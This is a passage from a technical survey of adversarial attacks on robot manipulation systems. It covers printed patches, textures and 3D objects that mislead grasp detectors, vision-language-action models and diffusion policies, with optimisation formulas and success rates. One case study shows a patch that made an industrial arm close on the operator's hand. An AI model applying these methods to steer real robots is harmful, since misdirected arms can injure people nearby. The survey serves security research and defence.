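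The camera's own errors can swamp a small relief. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured a camera mounted on a robot's wrist and fitted its noise as

$$\sigma(d) = 0.35\,\Big(\frac{d}{20\ \text{cm}}\Big)^{1.79}\ \text{mm}.$$

A 2 mm bump stands out at 20 cm, where the noise is 0.35 mm. At 60 cm the noise is 2.5 mm, larger than the bump, though a network could average out the noise over many pixels if the bump is broad. The camera also returned no depth for 3% to 22% of pixels, depending on distance. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) models similar noise, with extra missing depth at the edges of objects. Critical points often lie there, so a camera may remove some of the points most useful to an attacker.

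Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, did turn point shifts into printed objects, though against PointNet++ rather than a grasp detector. Their loss combines misclassification with two penalties:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x') + 5\,D_C(x', x) + 3\,D_K(x'), \qquad x' = x + \delta.$$

$D_C$ keeps the new points near the old ones, and $D_K$ penalises points that stray from their neighbours and would form spikes or loose fragments. The program also limits the movement of points into the object's interior, where a scanner couldn't see them, and uses a random subset of points at each step. It then fits a closed surface through the resulting points.

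Much of the effect disappeared when the classifier received a new sample of points from that surface. With the original shifted points, the untargeted attack fooled the 1,024-point version of PointNet++ almost every time. Averaged over six classes, it succeeded 95% of the time with the surface points closest to the shifted points, but only 50% with randomly chosen surface points. Attacks that aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class succeeded 72% of the time before surface fitting and 7% with random surface points. The lower figures are more relevant because a camera does not select points that favor the attack.

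Tsai and colleagues printed ten objects and scanned the prints, and seven still fooled the classifier. With only ten objects, the true success rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. The attack mostly failed on complex shapes and hollow ones such as bowls, because the scanner missed many points. Tsai and colleagues report no scans of unmodified prints, so printing and scanning alone may have caused some of the seven errors.

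A depth camera on a robot would capture less detail than their 3D scanner, which produced a mesh of each object. On a graspable object, the relief would also change how the fingers make contact. Goel and colleagues' deformed mustard bottle is the closest to a direct physical attack on a 6-DoF detector. Contact-GraspNet often failed to grasp it, even after replanning, but the deformation changed the bottle's whole shape, so the lower success rate can't be attributed to the network alone. The bad grasps that PointNetGPD missed are ambiguous in the same way.

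### Random noise and missing points

Direct tests on 6-DoF detectors have used unoptimised corruption. Cao and colleagues added random noise to point clouds, smoothed them or removed whole regions. They measured average precision, roughly the share of the 50 top-ranked grasps that pass a mechanics calculation, averaged over several friction coefficients. The table gives the results for the strongest corruption of each kind.

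| Detector | Clean | Noise | Smoothing | Missing regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSNet | 55.9 | 9.3 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| AnyGrasp | 60.4 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| MMGNet without colour | 64.3 | 15.5 | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| MMGNet | 67.0 | 39.3 | 59.1 | 61.3 |

Heavy noise did by far the most harm, halving AnyGrasp's precision, although its top-ranked grasp might still be good. The type of noise matters too. *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping* (2025) found that noise resembling a cheap depth camera's made estimates of surface direction unreliable, which especially hurt detectors that depend on them. Detectors that first convert the depth image into a coarse 3D grid were less affected.

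Rasool and colleagues found nearly the reverse in simulated visuomotor policies. Depth raised success on a cube-picking task by about ten percentage points, and most of that gain remained under noise 20 times the measured level. Holes covering about a sixth of the wrist camera's image removed the gain. One likely reason for the difference is that those policies also had colour images and could learn to ignore incomplete depth, whereas GSNet has only the points. The studies also corrupted their data to different degrees.

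Colour helped MMGNet under heavy noise. When Cao and colleagues corrupted the colour images instead, two of the five ways of combining colour with points did worse than using no colour. Blanking out part of the image reduced performance the most.

The real-robot trial included "adversarial" objects, but nobody had optimised them against the detectors. AnyGrasp succeeded in 108 of 148 attempts (73%) on these objects and 110 of 133 (83%) on household objects. MMGNet had a higher success rate on the adversarial set, with 114 of 140 (81%), but its lead over AnyGrasp could be due to chance.

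### Glass and polished metal

Some ordinary materials corrupt depth readings far more than small random errors do. *TransGraspNet* (2026) explains that the infrared light many depth cameras use passes through transparent objects, while shiny surfaces reflect it like a mirror. The camera may then return no depth, or the depth of something behind the object.

*UA-Depth* (2026) tested AnyGrasp on 20 cluttered scenes, each containing five objects, many of them transparent or reflective. AnyGrasp succeeded in 54.4% of grasps with the camera's raw depth and 76.7% after a network repaired the depth image. The arm, detector and control settings stayed the same, so the extra failures with raw depth came mainly from perception.

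In *HDCNet* (2025), a robot with another two-finger detector made five attempts on each of nine transparent or reflective objects. It succeeded in 15.6% of the 45 attempts with raw depth and 75.6% with repaired depth, but it grasped a reflective box only once in five attempts with either. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) tested a multi-fingered hand, which couldn't grasp a transparent storage box with raw depth but succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with repaired depth. For a transparent cup, repair raised the number of successes from 12 to 16 out of 20, a difference too small to be reliable.

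All of these sensor failures occurred naturally, with no attacker or optimisation. They suggest that covering part of an object with clear film or mirror-like tape could be a simpler way to disrupt a 6-DoF detector than adding a computed relief. The same area of ordinary shiny tape would therefore be a good control for an optimised surface.

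## What changes when a perturbation is printed and placed in the scene

An attacker who can edit a robot's camera frames controls every pixel exactly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for visuomotor policies, holds 150,528 numbers, and the attacker can choose new values for every frame. An attacker who prints a pattern and lays it on the table has much less control. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a square patch 25 cm wide with 50 by 50 colour cells. The patch has only 7,500 adjustable numbers, and their values stay fixed for the whole task.

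Confining the changes to a small area can make an attack less successful even before printing. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make five VLAs carry out an attacker's task instead of the user's. Changing every pixel by at most 8/255 succeeded in 85.2% of trials on average, compared with 53.5% for digital patches covering about 3.5% of the image. With patches, the rate fell from 94.0% to 19.2% for one model but rose slightly for another, from 56.8% to 58.8%. The two settings used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

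### Ink and light

Printers usually have enough resolution. The cells of the 25 cm patch are 5 mm wide, so a 300 dpi printer puts about 59 dots across each one.

Colour is harder to get right, because ink cannot reproduce every colour in a file and the camera adds its own shifts. If the camera reads printed black as 0.15 and white paper as 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pattern has lost 30% of its contrast. A digital perturbation limited to 8/255 changes each pixel by at most about 3% of the scale, so colour errors could easily exceed it, which is one reason physical patches tend to be garish.

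One remedy is to measure how printing and photographing change the colours. Ye and colleagues printed a chart of known colours, photographed it with the robot's camera and fitted a polynomial that predicts how the camera will record each colour. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network for the same purpose. The optimiser then works with the predicted colours.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) instead treated the colour error as random and searched for patterns that tolerate it. Their 3D-printed objects varied in colour from one print to the next, and a single fitted function can't correct that variation.

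Lighting further changes how a printed perturbation looks. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested textured objects designed to draw a real robot with a wrist camera towards them. In one environment, the objects succeeded in 50% to 57% of trials under five steady dim or bright settings, but in only 37% under changing light from an LED monitor. In the other environment, the rates were 47% to 53% under steady light and 33% under changing light. The samples were probably small, but changing light gave the lowest rate in both environments.

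### How many pixels the pattern gets

A camera's resolution and field of view determine how large the patch appears. For an image 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{112}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 194.$$

A flat object of width $W$ that faces the camera at distance $d$ spans $fW/d$ pixels. The 25 cm patch therefore spans about 48 pixels at 1 m, or roughly one pixel per cell. If the camera moves to 70° from the patch's normal, its image shrinks in one direction by a factor of $\cos 70^\circ \approx 0.34$, to about 17 pixels, so three rows of cells fall within each pixel.

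| Camera position | Size in the image | Pixels per cell | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, facing the patch | 48 × 48 | 1 × 1 | 5% |
| 1 m, 70° from the normal | 48 × 17 | 1 × 0.3 | 2% |
| 30 cm, facing the patch | 162 × 162 | 3 × 3 | 52% |

Even one pixel per cell doesn't reliably preserve the detail. If a black and white checkerboard has cells exactly one pixel wide and the camera moves sideways by half a pixel, less than 3 mm at this distance, each pixel covers half a black cell and half a white one, and the whole board turns grey. This doesn't happen to noise added directly to the pixels.

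Coarse blotches remain visible to the camera at 1 m, but fine detail is useful only when the camera is close. Lee and colleagues therefore optimised their textures for distant views first, then added detail for nearer ones. In simulation, with starting distances of 25 to 80 cm, this order drew the robot to the object in 80.4% of episodes, compared with 73.7% when optimising for all distances at once and 67.0% when working from near to far.

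Many robots have both a fixed camera and one on the wrist. A digital attacker could add different noise to each camera's image, but a printed pattern must work in both views at once. A tabletop patch may appear large in the wrist camera's image while the fixed camera views it at a steep angle. Solid objects keep a larger outline from the side, which is one reason some researchers put patterns on them instead.

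### Occlusion and resizing

The arm and other objects can hide part of a patch. In simulation, Huang and colleagues covered parts of patches that they had optimised against three VLAs that produce intermediate reasoning before acting. With 10% of the patch hidden at the edge, the models still completed the attacker's task 44%, 63% and 9% of the time. These rates were 3%, 20% and 0% when the hidden 10% was in the centre. None of the attacks worked with half the patch hidden.

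A 57 by 43 cm patch, printed as a tablecloth with objects placed on top, made a real robot complete the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, so a patch can still work when it is partly covered. The cloth was much larger than the study's standalone patch, which was 20 cm wide.

Resizing removes more detail. If a camera records 640 by 480 pixels and the software shrinks the image to 224 pixels across its shorter side, each new pixel combines roughly two by two original pixels. An attacker who adds noise after resizing avoids this loss. Many vision networks then divide the resized image into squares of 14 or 16 pixels. At 1 m, the patch covers only about three such squares in each direction, and about three by one when the camera is at 70°.

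To make a pattern less dependent on fine detail, Huang and colleagues penalise its total variation,

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{\Delta_v^2+\Delta_h^2},$$

where $\Delta_v$ and $\Delta_h$ are the differences in colour value between a pixel of the pattern and its neighbours below and to the right. A large block of one colour adds to this sum only at its edges, whereas a checkerboard adds to it at every cell. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 100 cut the share of fine detail in their patches from 28% to 0.4%. They wanted smoother patches mainly because people notice them less, but smooth patterns should also survive blur and resizing better.

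### Optimising for the average view

No pattern is likely to be the best one for every distance, angle and lamp, so attackers usually turn to expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. In the notation used earlier for physical attacks, it maximises the average loss:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(R(\theta, t)), y)\big].$$

Here $t$ is one random draw of viewpoint, lighting and colour error, $T$ is the distribution the attacker expects, and $R(\theta,t)$ is the image the camera would record. For a policy, $y$ can be the action it would take without the pattern. The program can't compute the average exactly, so at each step it samples some conditions, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

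Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour two 3D-printed objects so that an image classifier would label a turtle as a rifle and a baseball as an espresso. They walked around each object and took 100 photos of it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. For the baseball, the counts were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labelled unmodified prints correctly every time, so printing alone did not cause these errors.

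The more conditions the attacker includes in $T$, the stronger the pattern generally has to be, and EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside $T$.

An average success rate can also hide the angles from which a pattern fails. A pattern with an 80% success rate might work four times out of five from every angle, or always work from most angles and never from the rest. The two are equivalent against a classifier that looks at single photos, but the second may fail against a robot just as the gripper reaches the object.

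### Getting gradients back to the pattern

EOT uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each colour value in the pattern. A program could estimate these derivatives by changing one value at a time, but with 7,500 values each step would take thousands of renderings and network evaluations. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass, provided that every operation between the pattern and the loss is differentiable. Common robot simulators such as MuJoCo don't provide derivatives with respect to an object's appearance.

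The calculation itself is simple when the viewpoint and lighting are fixed. Each pixel is then a weighted sum of the pattern's colours plus whatever the rest of the scene contributes:

$$I = M\theta + b, \qquad \nabla_\theta L = M^\top \nabla_I L.$$

The matrix $M$ holds the weights, and $b$ holds the rest of the scene. If a pixel takes a quarter of its colour from each of four cells, and the loss rises by 0.8 for each unit of extra brightness in that pixel, each cell receives a gradient of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 from it. The program adds these up over all pixels and both cameras. A renderer that supplies such derivatives is called differentiable.

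For a flat patch, Liu and colleagues get the weights from geometry. Their program projects the patch's four corners into each camera's image, which gives a homography, a mapping between the flat pattern and its slanted outline. It then traces each pixel inside the outline back to a point on the pattern and blends the four nearest cells. (At a steep angle, where three rows of cells share a pixel, this blend uses only two of them. The computed image may therefore keep contrast that a real camera would average away.)

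Next, the program has to decide which pixels show the patch. Depth-aware compositing compares the patch's distance from the camera, $z_p$, with that of the original scene, $z_s$, at each pixel:

$$V = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_p \le z_s + \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad I' = V\,W + (1-V)\,I.$$

$W$ is the projected pattern, $I$ the original image and $\delta$ a small tolerance. If the patch is 1 m away and the gripper passes in front of it at 80 cm, $V$ is zero at the gripper's pixels, so they don't change. The tolerance prevents rounding errors from hiding a patch that lies directly on the table. The patch's colours don't affect $V$, so the program can treat $V$ as a constant when computing gradients.

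Some patch attacks omit this geometry. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) pastes its patch onto each frame with a random position, skew and rotation that preserve the patch's area. This covers many arrangements, but it allows the patch to hide the gripper, which a print on the table can't do. A real patch's area in the image also changes with distance, growing elevenfold in the example above as the camera approaches from 1 m to 30 cm.

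Curved objects need a full differentiable renderer. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renders the scene in MuJoCo and only the textured object in Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer. It copies the object's pose, the camera settings and the lighting from MuJoCo at every step so that the two images line up. A mask from MuJoCo determines which pixels to take from each image. The gradient reaches the texture through Nvdiffrast, while MuJoCo handles the physics. Lee and colleagues do much the same with another simulator.

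Lee et al. and Liu et al. tested their finished patterns with the simulator's ordinary renderer, where a pattern that relied on a flaw in the compositing would probably have failed. Lee et al.'s textures were less effective in physical tests than in simulation. Across two objects and two environments, they drew the robot in 74% of simulated trials on average and 59% of 120 real ones.

### What happens as the robot moves

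A patch that changes the robot's first movement also changes the next image. If $s_t$ is the state of the arm and objects at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy and $g$ the physics, then

$$a_t = \pi(R(\theta, s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t).$$

Whether an early error grows or disappears depends on how well the policy corrects itself. As a simple model, suppose the pattern pushes the arm $b$ millimetres off course at every step and the policy removes a fraction $k$ of the existing error:

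$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b.$$

With $b = 2$ mm and no correction, the arm is 120 mm off course after 60 steps. If the policy corrects 10% of the error at each step ($k = 0.1$), the error levels off at $b/k = 20$ mm, which can still be enough to miss a grasp. The pushes must also point in roughly the same direction, because 60 uncorrected pushes of 2 mm in random directions would typically move the arm only about 15 mm.

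If the pattern leaves the camera's view, $b$ drops to zero and the policy can recover. In the model, a 20 mm error then shrinks to about 2.4 mm within 20 steps. But the policy may not recover if the arm has already strayed far from the training demonstrations. The pattern can easily leave a wrist camera's view. At 30 cm, the example camera covers a strip only 35 cm wide, so moving it 30 cm sideways takes a centred 25 cm patch out of view.

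Lee and colleagues compared two goals for their textures. A texture optimised only to disrupt the policy's actions made the robot miss its target in 15.2% of episodes, while one optimised to attract the gripper, and so stay in view, made it miss in 81.8%. They attribute the difference to the robot recovering once the disruptive texture was out of view. That texture also changed the robot's movements by less than a tenth as much as the other on average, so it may have been weaker even while visible.

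A wrong movement is easy to correct while the arm crosses empty space but may not be when the fingers are closing. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to frames where the image features are changing quickly or where their rate of change shifts abruptly, which they expect to pick out events such as the start of a grasp.

Attackers often optimise a pattern on recorded frames, but once the pattern works, it takes the robot to states that the recording doesn't contain. In an example from Ye and colleagues, three such patterns produced actions close to the desired ones on the recorded frames but failed when the robot ran. Their method reruns the robot with the current pattern and computes new target actions for the states it reaches. Against one simulated VLA, this raised the patches' success rate on new layouts from 49.6% to 62.4%.

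In a test with printed patches, a real arm was told to pick up a toy bee. It took a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials with a patch made by the full closed-loop method, compared with 4 of 15 with a patch optimised on recorded frames. The difference could be due to chance.

Controlling a robot briefly is much easier than keeping control of it. Huang and colleagues' standalone patch disrupted a real robot's reasoning for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task, picking up a knife instead of a carrot, in only 5. They found that large arm movements often produced images unlike those used to optimise the patch. In other failures, the robot mistook the patch for the target.

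### A patch on a card, and the operator's hand

A card-picking robot shows how these losses add up in a complete system. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) attacked a card picker that a company had developed as a demonstration. It uses a UR10e, an industrial arm designed to work near people. A person holds out a card, a camera on the gripper films it, and a neural network called YOLO v3 locates the card in each frame.

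The software follows the card while its reported centre moves. Once the centre has stayed in the same place for two seconds, the software stops the detector and closes the gripper. A single bad frame therefore has no effect, but once the detector has stopped, new images cannot correct a mistake.

The attackers wanted the gripper to close on the operator's hand. They knew the network's parameters and the two-second rule. They could put a patch on the card but could not alter the software. The patch moves with the card, so it stays in view as long as the robot follows its target.

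YOLO v3 divides the image into cells at three scales. Each cell $i$ gets a score $o_i$ for containing any object and a score $c_i$ for containing a card. Written cell by cell, the loss that Jia and colleagues minimise is roughly

$$L = \sum_i A_i\,(o_i + c_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{\sum_i B_i\,(o_i + c_i)},$$

$$A_i = \text{ReLU}(o_i-\alpha)\,\text{ReLU}(c_i-\beta), \qquad B_i = \text{ReLU}(o_i-\alpha)\,\text{ReLU}(\beta-c_i).$$

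ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $A_i$ selects cells that the network classifies as a card and $B_i$ selects cells that it classifies as another object, such as the hand. Minimising the first term lowers the card's scores, and minimising the second raises the hand's scores because they are in the denominator.

If the network doesn't register the hand as an object, $B_i$ is zero and the loss gives the optimiser no direction for raising the hand's scores. Jia and colleagues found images where they couldn't raise the hand's score, and suggest the lighting or background looked too similar to the hand.

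They optimised the patch on 50 photos with different cards, people, distances and backgrounds. The program pasted it at random positions, mostly near the centre, and varied its size by up to 20%. To correct the colours, they scanned printed patches and measured how the colours differed from those in the file. This accounts for the printer's errors but not for the effects of the robot's camera or the room's lighting.

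Under the two-second rule, the false position has to hold for 60 consecutive frames if the camera delivers 30 frames per second. A patch that works in 95% of frames, independently each time, would pass with a probability of $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. At 99% per frame, the probability is 55%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true probability should be higher. The robot also keeps looking until some position is stable, which gives the patch repeated chances.

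| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, untargeted | The reported card centre moves | 30 of 30 images |
| Digital, targeted | The reported centre lands on the hand | 7 of 30 images |
| Real arm, untargeted | The gripper fails to take the card | 18 of 20 attempts |
| Real arm, targeted | The gripper hits the hand | 5 of 20 attempts |

The perfect digital score rests on a lenient criterion, because any movement of the centre counted as success. The smallest movement was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide. The average was 445 pixels, but that includes images where the network found no card and the program returned the corner of the image as the position. The definition of success for the untargeted physical attack is partly an inference, since Jia and colleagues define physical success only as hitting the hand. Their overall physical success rate of 57.5%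 combines two attacks with different aims.

The targeted attack worked about as often on the real arm (25%) as on digital images (23%), so printing may not have weakened it much. But with only 20 physical attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. In the other 15 attempts, the gripper closed somewhere other than on the card.

The paper reports no attempts with a plain sticker or random pattern of the same size. A detector trained on ordinary cards might also fail on either, particularly if it covered much of the card. This missing control matters most for the untargeted result. It's harder to see why a random sticker would send the gripper to the hand, although the hand is already close to any card a person holds out.

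The stability rule seems to have protected the operator while making it easier to stop the robot. Sometimes the detector drew the correct box around a patched card, but the gripper didn't pick it up. Jia and colleagues think the reported centre kept shifting, so the software never received a stable position. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot therefore needs to make the detected position jitter, without having to produce a consistent false detection.

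A separate hand detector could block the gripper whenever its target overlaps a hand, but it would not help the robot find the card. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter might weaken their attack.

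## Patches against imitation-learned and diffusion policies

The card picker used a detector to find the card and a fixed rule to decide when to grasp, but a visuomotor policy has neither. If the policy computes its action in one step, an attacker can treat it much like an image classifier. Diffusion policies looked harder to attack because they build each action over many steps, starting from random noise.

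### Why denoising seemed to offer protection

At each step $k$, a diffusion policy predicts the noise in its current action $a_k$ and removes part of it:

$$a_{k-1} = \alpha\big(a_k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(a_k, k, \phi(I))\big) + \sigma z.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network that predicts the noise, $\phi(I)$ denotes the features an image encoder extracts from the camera image $I$, and $z$ is fresh random noise. The other symbols set the size of the step. A common choice is 100 steps.

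To learn how one pixel affects the finished action, an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 100 evaluations of the network, which is slow. The randomness also seemed to help the defender, because the same image leads to a slightly different action each time, and a perturbation that spoils one action might leave the next intact.

However, the same image features enter every step. As a simple model, suppose that an altered image makes the steps converge on a wrong position $b$, and that each step removes a fraction $r$ of the remaining distance to it. After $K$ steps the action is

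$$a_0 = b + (1-r)^K (a_K - b).$$

With $r = 0.05$ and 100 steps, an action that starts 100 mm from $b$ ends up 0.6 mm from it. Denoising removes almost all of the random start but none of the attacker's error, because that error is in $b$ itself. (The model leaves out tasks with several good solutions, where the random start can decide which one the robot follows.)

Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, found similar results when optimising patches for a simulated block-pushing policy. Patches optimised with a single random start shifted the robot's planned movement by 141 pixels in a workspace 512 pixels wide. Averaging over eight random starts gave 139 pixels, so the randomness barely hindered the attack. Optimising through one denoising step gave a shift of 52 pixels, through 3 steps 140, and through 20 steps 152. An attacker therefore needs to backpropagate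 through a few steps, but not the whole chain.

### Attacking the noise prediction

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, avoided the chain altogether. Their program takes a good action sequence $\tau^*$, either from the training demonstrations or from the policy itself, and adds noise $\epsilon_k$. It then searches for an image change $\delta$ that makes the network guess this noise badly, by minimising

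$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tau^* + \epsilon_k,\; k,\; I+\delta) - \epsilon_k\big\|^2.$$

The attack objective is the policy's training loss with the sign reversed. Each gradient needs only one evaluation of the noise-prediction network, regardless of the number of denoising steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $\tau^*$ with the movement they want and drops the minus sign, so that the network treats that movement as the clean one.

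On a policy that lifts a cube, computing the perturbation for one planned movement took about 70 seconds through the full sampler, 6 seconds through an 8-step version and under 2 seconds with the noise-prediction loss. Task success under the targeted versions of these attacks was 52%, 24% and 2%, respectively. In a second task, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto an outline, and the score is the share of the outline that the block covers. All three attacks resulted in the same Push-T score, so the noise-prediction loss was faster there but no more effective.

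The untargeted version was much weaker on the cube, leaving success at 62%. One likely reason is that it rewards errors in any direction, which can partly cancel from one plan to the next, like the randomly directed pushes in the earlier model of a drifting arm. The targeted version always pushes towards the same extreme action.

In a targeted attack, the attacker can also choose roughly where the robot heads. Chen and colleagues brought a policy's planned positions to within 5 cm of a chosen point in a task where the robot moves a drinks can between bins. They limited the noise to 6% of the brightness range, twice the study's usual limit, and recomputed it for every plan.

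Even 1.3 seconds per plan would be too slow for many real robots, and the policy on Yin and colleagues' wheeled robot runs eight times a second. A simulator can pause while the attacker computes, but on hardware an attacker would more likely use a fixed perturbation prepared in advance.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the attack works mainly by corrupting the image encoder. They measured how far the encoder's features moved on 1,000 training images and found that optimised noise moved them much further than random noise did. They also compared a policy that the attack defeated with one that it did not, and concluded that the attack's success was associated with a larger change in the features. A comparison of only two policies is weak evidence at best. Any attack through the image must also pass through the encoder, so a large change there doesn't rule out a weakness in the later network.

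### The same policies under pixel noise and under a patch

Chen and colleagues tested whole-image noise and patches on eight publicly released policies, two for each of four tasks. One policy in each pair uses a convolutional network (CNN) as its noise-prediction network, and the other uses a transformer. The tasks are lifting the cube, moving the can, fitting a square nut over a peg ("Square"), and assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it ("Tool hang").

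Each entry in the table is the share of 50 simulated trials in which the robot completed the task. All the optimised attacks are untargeted, and the noise changes each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range.

| Policy | No attack | Fixed noise | Noise recomputed for each plan | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, CNN | 98% | 0% | 2% | 90% | 16% |
| Can, transformer | 92% | 10% | 2% | 94% | 44% |
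| Lift, CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift, transformer | 100% | 80% | 62% | 90% | 82% |
| Square, CNN | 94% | 62% | 38% | 80% | 72% |
| Square, transformer | 92% | 4% | 0% | 54% | 34% |
| Tool hang, CNN | 80% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 48% |
| Tool hang, transformer | 86% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Average | 93% | 32% | 26% | 72% | 50% |

Fixed noise prepared in advance was nearly as effective as recomputed noise, leaving the robots with an average success rate of 32%, compared with 26%. The optimised patch was less effective, and the robots still succeeded half the time. The CNN policy for Tool hang failed every trial under fixed noise but completed 48% of trials with the patch.

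The gap is wider after accounting for the control patterns. Random noise of the same strength lowered the average only from 93% to 90%, so nearly all the damage from the optimised noise came from the optimisation. A random patch lowered it to 72%, which is about half the damage the optimised patch did. For the Tool hang transformer, a meaningless coloured square on the table cut success from 86% to 12%. That policy fits the third cause of failure, in which any unfamiliar object would have disrupted the robot.

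Optimisation clearly mattered on the can task, where the optimised patch cut success by 74 and 50 percentage points more than a random patch did. For the other six policies, the extra drop averaged only 9 points, and with 50 trials per condition, none of those differences is convincing on its own. If Chen and colleagues had left out the random patch results, the attack would have looked much stronger than it was.

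The noise attack was digital and altered every camera image directly. The patch was a texture on a thin 6 cm box that the simulator rendered on the table, usually in a random position. Chen and colleagues call it a physical patch, but they never printed it and ran all their tests in simulation. The tests therefore covered changes of perspective and possible occlusion, but not the effects of printing, real lighting or a real camera.

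The patch had other disadvantages besides being placed in the scene. For policies that read two frames from each of two cameras at 84 by 84 pixels, the noise attack could adjust 84,672 numbers. The patch had only 867, though each could take any value. The program also optimised the patch only for the side camera, by pasting it onto recorded frames with random shifts, rotations and skews but always at the same scale. The wrist camera could also see the finished patch, at sizes the optimisation had not covered. The study did not test the same patch by pasting it into the images during a trial. Such a test would have shown how much of the loss of effectiveness came from the patch's small size and how much from the rendering.

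On the Lift task, the CNN policy withstood every attack, including the targeted ones. Picking up a cube allows large errors, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the targeted attack reduced the transformer's success on the same task to 2%.

### One perturbation against five kinds of policy

Chen and colleagues studied only diffusion policies, so their results don't show whether other imitation-learned policies are easier to attack. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, compared diffusion policy with four other methods of behaviour cloning, or learning to copy demonstrated actions:

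- Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts one action directly from the image.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images and predicts a mixture of several likely actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) gives every possible action an "energy" and searches for the action with the lowest.
- VQ-BET, a transformer, first picks from a learned list of typical actions and then refines its choice.

All five policies used the same type of image encoder, but each method trained its own copy. For each policy, Patil and colleagues computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes applied to every frame. They then added the pattern to the other four policies' images to test whether an attacker could succeed without access to the victim's parameters. The perturbations were all digital and covered the whole image, and every trial took place in simulation.

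The table gives task success on Lift and the score on Push-T.

| Victim | Lift, random noise | Lift, own pattern | Lift, other methods' patterns | Push-T, random noise | Push-T, own pattern | Push-T, other methods' patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cloning | 96% | 0% | 82–100% | 60% | 10% | 14–27% |
| LSTM-GMM | 84% | 0% | 0–50% | 61% | 9% | 8–14% |
| IBC | 80% | 64% | 72–84% | 64% | 14% | 24–47% |
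| Diffusion policy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% | 14% | 61–80% |
| VQ-BET | 98% | 0% | 94–98% | 55% | 8% | 17–31% |

In Patil and colleagues' table, the diffusion policy resisted patterns made for other policies. It failed completely on Lift under a pattern made for itself, so denoising gave it no protection from an attacker who had its parameters. Patil and colleagues call diffusion policies the most robust of the five, which is a broader claim than the table supports.

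The patterns transferred unevenly between methods. On Push-T, the pattern made for the diffusion policy cut the other four methods' success rates to between 10% and 27%, but none of their patterns took the diffusion policy below 61%. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of policy a robot runs might therefore do better to develop the pattern on a diffusion policy. LSTM-GMM was the most vulnerable method, and on Lift a pattern made for vanilla cloning reduced its success rate to zero.

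IBC seems to have held up best on Lift, but its results are hard to interpret. For IBC's own pattern on Push-T, the paper gives 14% in one table and 63% in another. IBC also hardly works on the two harder tasks, Can and Square, even without an attack.

Changing the encoder weakened the attack in some cases. When Patil and colleagues applied patterns made for the ResNet-18 encoder to diffusion policies with the larger ResNet-50, success on Lift stayed at 100% and the score on Push-T fell from 78% to 54%. For vanilla cloning and LSTM-GMM on Push-T, the patterns still cut the score by more than half. Patterns also transferred between tasks, though unevenly. The pattern made for the diffusion policy on Lift reduced success on Can by 45% and on Square by only 7%.

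Patil and colleagues also tried recomputing the perturbation for every frame. On Lift, this was often less effective than a fixed pattern, although it should be at least as effective. Vanilla cloning still succeeded 48% of the time and the diffusion policy 25%, whereas the fixed patterns had reduced both to zero. This may be because a fixed pattern pushes the arm the same way in frame after frame, while recomputed ones can push it in different directions. If so, being unable to change weakens a printed patch less than one might expect, provided that the patch stays in view.

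For diffusion policies, the per-frame attack acted only late in the denoising, when the action has begun to take shape. Patil and colleagues say that this cut the computation by 80% compared with attacking every step. (Their published pseudocode, read literally, attacks 79 of the 100 steps, so either the saving or the pseudocode is wrong.)

Robustness also depends on how often the policy processes a new image. When Patil and colleagues let the robot carry out more of each planned chunk of actions on Lift, the diffusion policy became more robust to the fixed pattern. They suggest this is because the policy takes in fewer corrupted images, so fewer errors accumulate. However, the robot also reacts more slowly to real changes, such as a cube that slips.

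They also tested randomised smoothing, a defence from image classification that averages the predictions for many noisy copies of the same image. Against the per-frame attack on Lift, it raised the diffusion policy's success from 25% to 98%. On Push-T it made almost no difference, raising the score from 23% to 24%. Patil and colleagues point out that Push-T often has several good moves. If the robot can go round the block to the left or to the right, averaging the two moves sends it straight into the block.

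### Steering the robot with a set of patches

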